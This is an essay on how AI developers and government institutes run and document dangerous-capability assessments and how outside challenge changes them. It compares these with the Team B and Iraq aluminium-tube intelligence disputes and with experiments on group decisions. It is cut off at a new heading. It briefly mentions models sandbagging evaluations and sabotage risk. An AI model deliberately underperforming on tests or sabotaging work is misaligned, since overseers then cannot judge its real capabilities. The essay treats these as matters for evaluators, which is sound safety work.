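# How AI developers and governments document dangerous-capability assessments, and what outside challenge changes

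## What a capability assessment claims and how it can be challenged

A dangerous-capability assessment is a judgement about whether an AI model could give serious help with something that causes severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Many assessments also cover whether a model could automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. Developers of the most advanced models make these judgements before release, and some governments run institutes that make their own. A developer that judges a model incapable of such help can release it with ordinary safeguards, but if it judges otherwise, it has usually promised, in a policy it wrote itself, to take further precautions.

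Five organisations recur in the public record. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sets out its rules in a policy, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has a Responsible Scaling Policy. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests models and reviews developers' arguments about them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI works with both institutes, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

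### From threat scenario to release decision

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest general account of how an assessment works, though its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of developers describing their own practice. The developer first works with specialists to write a threat scenario, which describes how an attacker could cause harm, including who the attacker is, what they must do and where they would get stuck. The scenario is the basis for a set of tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations. Analysts compare the test scores with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Their conclusion informs the decision to release, restrict or hold back the model.

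The threshold tends to be the least precise part of a capability assessment's argument. In Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a capability threshold identifies an ability that matters to a particular threat scenario, which leaves open how much of the ability is too much. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, but it doesn't specify a score. The threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly trace back to automation. Even so, Anthropic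 concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

In an invented example, a developer worries about a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus but would get stuck when experiments fail. The developer writes 100 questions, each describing a failed experiment and asking what went wrong. The model answers 62 percent correctly, while virologists who take the same test average 60 percent. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" novices, but nobody has written down what score would meet that standard.

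Two analysts can accept the model's score of 62 percent and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. One thinks it has, because a novice can now get an expert's advice at any time. The other thinks it hasn't, because a novice with that advice still lacks hands-on skill. The model's two-point lead over the virologists doesn't settle the matter, because with 100 questions, sampling error alone is nearly ten points in each direction. The virologists' score of 60 percent also depends on who they were, how long they had and whether they could look things up. Even if they had scored 90 percent, the first analyst would still have a case, since a novice might score 20 percent alone and gain a good deal from an adviser who is right 62 percent of the time.

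The two analysts lack a rule that links the score to a conclusion, preferably one written before the test. The rule might say to assume that failed experiments still stop the novice if the score is below 30 percent, and to measure uplift if it is above 30. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Suppose the developer then gives 80 novices a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, and 12 of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without it. The uplift is ten percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 29. The developer has now measured something close to what the threshold is about, but it still has to decide whether ten points is "significant" and whether doubt should count for or against release.

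The Forum's account describes both of these tests and a third that takes less effort. In this third test, a relative capability assessment, the developer shows that a new model scores consistently below an older one that it already considers safe. The result is only as reliable as the developer's judgement of the older model. The 100 questions are a bottleneck assessment, which depends on the specialists having identified the right bottleneck. The trial with novices is a small threat simulation, which doesn't rely on that assumption but takes much more time and many more people.

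Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that the model met it. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards. Thresholds can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A claim that a model is below a threshold therefore means little unless readers know which version of the policy defined that threshold.

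### Why a failed test may prove little

Many assessments aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They rely on a rule-out argument, roughly: if the model had the ability, it would have passed this test; it failed; so it lacks the ability. The first premise is the weaker one, because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with what a determined user could get it to do.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques: prompts that make the model break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, many attempts from which the tester picks the best, and software "scaffolds" that let the model work through a task in stages. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training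 would have.

A model's test results also depend on its budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers varied how many tokens an AI agent could use before the test cut it off. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model they tested completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A rule-out argument based on the smaller budget would have been accurate about the model's performance in that test but wrong about its ability. *Frontier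 Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, treats a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

The effect isn't universal. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. But developers do fail to draw out models' full capabilities. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the models. A model may also fail a test because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

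How much elicitation is enough seems to depend on the attacker in the scenario. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls it plausible that Claude Opus 4 could reliably do many hour-long programming tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over a thousand samples. It does not count this as strong evidence of danger, partly because nobody would find such a set-up practical, though that reason weakens as computing gets cheaper.

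By February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI-research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that the case for safety would not depend on that conclusion alone.

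### What each document commits its author to

The system card is the oldest of the usual documents. A developer publishes it with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. The card commits the developer to the results but not necessarily to an argument. It can list dozens of scores without indicating which one would have changed the decision if it had come out differently.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a risk report must explain how a model's capabilities, the threat scenarios and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall level of risk, and say why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Outsiders can now challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI valued the new reports for their transparency but noted that they rely largely on self-reporting by the company.

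A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is stricter in form than a risk report. Its author sets out the claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions, and the conditions under which the claims hold, and so commits to withdrawing or repairing any claim whose assumptions fail. In practice, the line between a good risk report and a safety case is blurry. METR criticized Anthropic's 2025 report partly because it stopped short of a safety case. METR wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that would have reversed its conclusion if the results had been different.

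The fourth document is the evaluator's report, in which an outside evaluator gives a verdict under its own name. METR graded Anthropic's claims separately on whether the information was adequate, how rigorous the analysis was and how far METR agreed. It reserved the label "critical" for problems likely to affect the main conclusion. The terms on which an evaluator publishes are also worth checking. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications, and says it does so for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It pays assessors who accept payment regardless of what they find.

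### Four ways to contest an assessment

In a methodology review, outside experts critique the developer's tests without repeating them. They might notice that a biology test measures textbook microbiology and barely covers weapon-making, or that it assumes that all users are equally skilled. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends doing this while the developer can still change the design, but acknowledges that it cannot catch errors that appear only when the test is run. Methodology review suits experiments that few outsiders could afford to repeat, which is why OpenAI chose it for the open-weight model it released in 2025.

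External reviewers assess the developer's whole argument, judging whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion (the Forum calls this "holistic review"). They look for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. METR objected when Anthropic cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safety training) as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work, because METR saw almost no connection between the two. Reviewers who work from documents cannot easily tell whether the safeguards work in practice as described, and they mostly consider only the dangers on the developer's list.

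An independent assessment falls outside that list, because outsiders make their own estimate of a risk or capability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. Independent assessments are limited by the access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator can only send queries and read outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internals and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to fine-tune. It adds that evaluators are also constrained by information and time, and notes that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access leads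 to false negatives, where evaluators miss dangerous abilities that exist. A hurried independent test is therefore worse than uninformative, since a developer can cite the clean result to support mistakenly ruling out a dangerous capability.

Employees who object to an assessment may know things that outsiders never learn, such as that the team dropped a test or got an odd result that nobody wrote up. Anthropic has formal channels for some internal dissent. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team drafted an internal review of the 2025 sabotage report, and staff have a procedure for reporting breaches of company policy. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. But staff may share the blind spots of the colleagues they criticise, which is the worry behind research on groupthink. The public also seldom learns of an objection that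 management rejected unless a law or contract provides a way to disclose it.

### Did the challenge help?

Any such challenge, whether to an intelligence estimate or a system card, can be judged by whether it made the assessors state their reasoning, whether it changed the text or the estimate, and whether any change was an improvement.

The first question can usually be answered from documents. In the invented example, it would be enough for a critic to get the developer to state the missing rule about scores. The second question takes a little more care, because the text and the estimate can change independently. A developer may add three paragraphs of caveats and keep the same conclusion.

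The hardest claim to check in a capability assessment is its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. People can check a weather forecaster's record because she makes a forecast every day and they can see whether it rained. The catastrophes in these assessments are rare and may never happen. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance of one at 1 percent, and a critic persuades her to lower it to 0.1 percent. A year without a catastrophe would barely favour the critic, because the first estimate gave that outcome a probability of 99 percent and the second 99.9 percent. It would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and that assumes the risk stays constant even though new models arrive every few months. Precautions make the record still harder to interpret, since a high estimate may lead a developer to add safeguards that prevent the event that would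 have supported it.

A flaw in the argument also doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research, and found the evidence inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A better argument from Anthropic would have given readers good reason to believe the conclusion, but it would not have made the estimate more accurate.

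Claims about a model's capabilities are easier to check than claims about the risk of catastrophe. If a developer reports that a model cannot complete a certain attack on a simulated network, another team can repeat the test with twenty times as many tokens and might disprove the claim within weeks. No comparable experiment can show whether releasing the model added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a pandemic.

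## Rival analysts in intelligence: Team B in 1976 and the Iraq weapons estimate of 2002

Intelligence agencies were estimating hidden dangerous capabilities long before anyone tested an AI model, and later evidence made it possible to check much of two American estimates. In 1976 a group of outsiders known as Team B attacked the government's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces as too complacent. In 2002 government specialists disputed a claim that Iraq was buying parts for uranium enrichment. Team B was wrong on several of the points that could be checked, and the specialists were right about the parts, yet Team B seems to have influenced official opinion more than the specialists did.

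Each dispute concerned a National Intelligence Estimate, a document in which the American intelligence agencies give their joint judgement on a question. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, was responsible for both estimates.

### The challenge to the Soviet estimate

Team B began with the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members thought that the national intelligence estimates understated Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, suggested with the support of every agency chief that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses in it, and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. The main official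 account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

Three outside panels received the agencies' secret data. According to Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a profile that quotes critics of the exercise, one panel studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, a second the accuracy of intercontinental missiles, and a third Soviet policy and objectives. "Team B" usually means the third panel, which Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired. Members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the panellists. The CIA memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists two generals and the future deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz among those present, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator,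 who did join.

The panel's report, which the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints in part, describes the panel's task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimate held. A CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, describes the purpose in much the same way. The board did not commission a panel to argue for a less alarming reading. Ambiguous data can often support both readings, so a good case for the more alarming one shows little about which is true.

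Pipes and his colleagues argued that the estimators had read American ideas into Soviet behaviour. American nuclear posture rested on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in reply. According to Team B, Soviet military writers still treated nuclear war as something a country could fight and win. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the panel in a statement printed with the Senate report, argued that if the Soviet Union had built its forces to win, it made no sense to measure them by the standards of mutual destruction. The panel reinterpreted one Soviet programme after another on this basis, including missiles, the Backfire bomber, civil defence and anti-submarine research.

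### What Team B changed, and whether it was right

The agencies and the panels wrote their drafts separately and then met formally three times. There was give-and-take on the technical questions, where the Senate committee judged the panels' contribution constructive, but little on Soviet objectives. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had completely reversed the estimate. Wallop noted that the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning wars but still compared the two sides' forces by the standards of mutual destruction. It's hard to tell how much Team B contributed even to that mention.

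Team B had a larger effect outside the estimate. Details leaked to the press, and by early 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the panel's central claim, that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States in strategic arms, had gone from heresy to respectability. *Team B*, a later article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explores whether the outsiders contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s.

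Moynihan and Wallop thought that the panel's critics had missed the point. In Wallop's telling, the estimators had been wrong in the same direction for ten years. They predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed it by much, and then that it would not seek the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Agencies that disagreed could say so only in "little footnotes". Moynihan argued that if the board wanted to know why the estimates had misled, it was reasonable to pick people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have picked analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist.

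Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. The committee's own criticism was narrower. It considered outside review legitimate but thought that choosing the panel on objectives from one part of the spectrum of opinion had predetermined the result. It also found that this panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Without those alternatives, it is harder to judge who was right, because an alternative estimate contains predictions that can be checked against events.

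The committee declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess an estimate's quality while ignoring its accuracy. That seems correct, but the later record gave his side little support. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union had by then. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed one anyway. A CIA review in 1989 concluded that nearly every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The underestimates Wallop complained about were real, but they came mostly from the 1960s and early 1970s. By the time the board got its experiment, official estimates had probably begun to overstate the pace of modernisation, and Team B was pushing them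 further from the truth.

Claims about Soviet aims are harder to check than claims about bombers. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and diplomat, as remarking that the panel's more ominous findings were "not surprising" given its ominous assumptions. But the challenge did expose how little of their reasoning the agencies had written down. The Senate committee found the estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. A later memorandum in the CIA's files called for a study that would probably need outside scholars and would clearly spell out any alternative conclusions.

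### The aluminium tubes

To make a uranium bomb, a country has to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas in a tube, called a rotor, at very high speed. Iraq had hidden a large enrichment programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and the American analysts who had missed it did not want to be fooled again. At the end of 2000 they saw no firm sign that Iraq had restarted the programme. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and they obtained samples when foreign authorities stopped a shipment.

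The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed and Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman led, reconstructed the argument that followed in 2005. According to its *Case Study*, CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. They argued that the material, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what a conventional weapon needed. The tubes also resembled the rotors in two old centrifuge designs. Neither design was ideal, but the analysts reasoned that Iraq would build what it could. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, added that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

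The Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, thought that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. The department argued that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuges made from them would have had a fifth to a quarter of the enrichment capacity of a prototype that Iraq had built before 1991, so Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking the bomb had ever run. The department conceded that someone could build a centrifuge from the tubes but thought it unlikely that Iraq meant to. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed.

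Much of this dispute was over facts that somebody could have looked up. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, though the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the tubes were a high priority, though an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances.

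### A printed dissent and an unchanged judgement

In the estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they called its pursuit of aluminium tubes "compelling evidence". The key judgements noted in parentheses that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not part of the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau set out an alternative view under its own name, but its argument about the tubes appeared much further back in the document. A summary for the president also included the bureau's opinion that the evidence indicated "at most" a limited effort.

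A patient reader of the estimate could therefore learn that the government's main nuclear experts rejected its central piece of evidence. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2003) found that when senior officials first publicised the tubes in early September 2002, they spoke as if nobody disagreed with their interpretation.

The judgement survived largely for reasons unrelated to the strength of the objection. The Army centre's opinion gave CIA analysts more confidence, although the centre had not known the basic facts about the Iraqi rocket. The CIA told policymakers that agencies disagreed about the most likely use of the tubes but agreed that they *could* serve in centrifuges. This was accurate but was very little evidence of what Iraq intended. At the meeting to settle the text, the agencies that intercept communications and analyse satellite images sided with the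 CIA, leaving the nuclear specialists in a minority.

The Energy Department then weakened its own objection by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Those grounds included attempts to buy magnets and a report about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Its analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" otherwise. Only the State Department's bureau still disagreed with the main conclusion.

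Analysts had also adopted an assumption that was very hard to dislodge. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, they treated its statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and so as evidence for the centrifuge theory. Team B made a similar mistake when it speculated about undetected submarine sensors, because it did not count the lack of evidence against their existence.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991 and that rocket production best explained its interest in the tubes. The group also found that Iraq had accepted poorer home-made tubes for its rockets while still seeking precise ones abroad, an inconsistency it attributed largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials.

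### Whether "groupthink" explains the failure

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the key judgements in the 2002 estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it (CNN, 2004). It blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active weapons programmes and called the result groupthink, a cohesive group's tendency to reach agreement by neglecting doubts and alternatives. The committee also found that the agencies had not explained the uncertainties behind their judgements (PBS, *Intelligence Failures Background Report*).

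Lord Butler's British review of the same year examined a more cautious assessment. British analysts had thought the tubes would need modification and had no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear programme. Butler found that the government's public dossier made the tubes look more incriminating by leaving out the need for substantial re-engineering. He wrote, in a line the Carnegie Endowment quotes, that readers may have got the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. He also thought analysts had tended to overreact to earlier errors, which fits the American fear of repeating 1991.

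The Robb-Silberman commission mostly blamed poor intelligence collection and analytical technique. In its account, analysts turned a reasonable hypothesis about Iraq into a presumption and began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons of mass destruction. Walter Slocombe, who presented the findings in the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, spoke of "confirmation bias" and said analysts had never asked what Iraq would look like without such weapons.

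Groupthink does not explain the judgement about the tubes well, because the agencies argued about them openly for more than a year. The political scientist Robert Jervis also objected that the theory describes small, close-knit groups, whereas this judgement came from several large organisations. The theory may fit the CIA's own weapons analysts better than the intelligence agencies as a whole.

Another objection is that blaming groupthink and poor technique excuses politicians. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, but the Arms Control Association reports that it also described analysts as working in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sharp shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Cirincione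 (2005) thought that the commission's evidence contradicted its conclusion, because its report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning "Curveball", a defector whose stories about mobile biological laboratories turned out to be false. The Energy Department analyst's admission also suggests that people can adjust a judgement to suit the political climate without being ordered to.

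The remedy depends on why analysts failed to challenge one another. An assigned sceptic might have helped if they had merely stopped doubting one another, but would have done little without protection if they feared for their careers. On the narrow question of the tubes, the specifications of the Italian rocket would have been more useful than a sceptic, protected or not.

### Four procedures for challenging a judgement

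The agencies already had formal ways to challenge their assumptions, and the Senate committee criticised them for not using them. In the simplest, a **key assumptions check**, analysts write down their current conclusion, list every premise it depends on, ask why they believe each one, and work out what would happen to the conclusion if that premise were false. For the tubes, the list would have included "Iraq is rebuilding its programme", "Iraq would settle for an old centrifuge design" and "these tubes are unsuitable for rockets". The last premise was false, and the Energy Department's August 2001 report was enough to show it.

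In **devil's advocacy**, a manager assigns someone to argue against the group's preferred conclusion, whatever that person believes. The advocate picks the most vulnerable assumptions, looks for weak or deceptive evidence behind them, and presents the best opposing case to the people responsible for the judgement. In 2002, by contrast, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau offered authentic dissent, because they actually thought the CIA was wrong about the tubes.

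In a competing-teams exercise, each team takes a different hypothesis, examines the same data, and writes out its assumptions, main evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The teams then debate before a panel of peers or managers, who look for gaps and decide what further information would help. The 1976 exercise had teams and debates, but Team B did not deliver the alternative estimates needed for a direct comparison.

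**Analysis of competing hypotheses**, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, takes more work. Analysts list all the reasonable explanations and all the significant evidence, including things they would expect to see but haven't. In a matrix, they mark how well each item fits each hypothesis. They discard items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because those don't change the odds. Then they try to disprove the hypotheses and prefer the one with the least evidence against it, which often isn't the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, they test how far the result depends on a few items, report the rejected hypotheses too, and say what future evidence would change their minds.

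The matrix below covers the tubes and uses facts from the commission's account that analysts knew or could have found before the war. The ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | Rocket bodies | Centrifuge rotors |
|---|---|---|
| High-strength alloy | Fits | Fits |
| Same dimensions as the Nasser 81 | Fits | Fits poorly, unless by coincidence or disguise |
| Narrow tube with thick walls | Fits | Fits poorly, though the CIA disagreed |
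| Tight tolerances | Fits poorly, as they seem excessive | Fits poorly, as Iraq's earlier centrifuges had tighter ones |
| Enough tubes for 100,000 or more centrifuges | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Price of up to $17.50 | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | Fits | Fits, as a cover story |

The alloy, the price and Iraq's statement fit both rockets and centrifuges, so they don't help to decide between them. The tolerances count slightly against each. The other three rows of the matrix favour rockets, and the match with the Nasser 81 counts the most. An analyst who wrongly believed, as the Army centre did, that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets would have filled in the matrix differently and might well have concluded that they were for centrifuges. The method can't correct a false entry, but it does show colleagues which entry to check. Researchers have since run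 trials to see whether such procedures make analysts more accurate.

### What analysts must now write down

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2004, created the post of Director of National Intelligence and requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis where appropriate. The act also requires someone to review finished reports to check whether they describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate intelligence from assumptions, and include alternative analyses where appropriate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turns these requirements into standards for analysts.

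The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain what makes their judgements uncertain. They must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is false. Where appropriate, they should also name the developments that would change the judgement, which is close to what METR later asked of Anthropic. The directive assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and it forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

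Several of these demands closely resemble the Senate committee's 1978 recommendations after Team B, which were to show the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind rival readings and to highlight changes from past estimates. The 2002 estimate already met part of that standard because it printed the dissents. The later directive would also have required an explanation of what justified the change since December 2000, when the agencies had seen no major steps towards reviving Iraq's nuclear programme. An honest explanation would have had to rely heavily on the aluminium tubes.

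## Experiments on dissent, accountability and structured argument

Psychologists have tested several of these procedures on problems with known answers, so they could see whether challenge brought people closer to the right answer. The histories of the Soviet and Iraqi estimates allow that comparison only in places. But most of the volunteers in the experiments were students with little at stake.

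### Groupthink and its mixed record

Irving Janis, an American psychologist, set out his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. He had studied decisions that ended badly, including the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In the bad cases he saw close-knit groups, cut off from outside advice, with a leader who pushed a preferred option and no methodical way of deciding. Members kept their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who voiced them. According to The Psychologist, Janis thought decisions about matters such as war cause stress, which people relieve by avoiding or explaining away bad news.

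Groupthink theory became popular long before anyone had tested it properly. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed only eleven laboratory studies, although hundreds of publications had cited Janis. The experiments gave little support to Janis's view that cohesion was the most important cause of groupthink. In one, members of non-cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive groups. A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

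The evidence about leaders was more consistent. Groups with a directive leader usually mentioned fewer facts, considered fewer solutions and went along with the leader's choice. In one experiment, they did so even though they privately agreed with it less. However, another study found that groups whose leaders promoted a favourite solution considered more alternatives.

Historical case studies have given groupthink theory more support, but the people who code them already know which decisions ended in disaster. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed", and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. The theory is therefore a poor way to predict which team of assessors will go wrong. The finding about leaders is more useful, because it implies that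 a head of safety who announces the expected verdict before the discussion starts will probably hear less of the evidence against it.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also go wrong without anyone suppressing a doubt. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, and the other two had four each. Of the 18 groups in which every member read everything, 83 percent chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read about all four of A's faults but only two of his eight good qualities, and each read about a different two. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A. Discussion didn't correct the bias. Where the information members read favoured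 candidate B, his support rose from 61 percent of members before the discussion to 75 percent after it.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 percent of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

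Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate, A, so they arranged the information in some groups to make half the members lean towards B and half towards C. Only 12 percent of those groups chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups steered towards B alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

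In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea again with a better design. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven merits and three faults, and each of the others had four merits and six faults. The experimenters divided the information so that the best candidate looked mediocre to each student. They then asked the students for their individual preferences and used the answers to assemble groups that agreed or disagreed.

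| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for like-minded groups. Members of one like-minded group only told each other their preferences and discussed no facts. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

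The gain from disagreement alone is uncertain. It was 19 percentage points, but with so few groups the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 3 to 35. The larger gain, from having someone who is right, is more certain, though the experimenters could not assign people to that condition entirely at random. A developer choosing outside reviewers also cannot know in advance which of them is right. The members of Team B sincerely disagreed with the official estimate, and on several points they were further from the truth than the estimate was.

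Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how many facts they discussed that just one member had known beforehand. The order of discussion may matter too. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, summarises experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which groups chose better if members shared new information first and kept their opinions until the end.

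Capability assessments probably involve many facts that only one team member knows. An engineer might know that a test kept crashing, or a virologist that a step in the threat scenario is easier than it looks. A reviewer may do more good by asking each of them privately what they know than by asking the whole team whether it agrees with the conclusion.

### Assigned critics and real opponents

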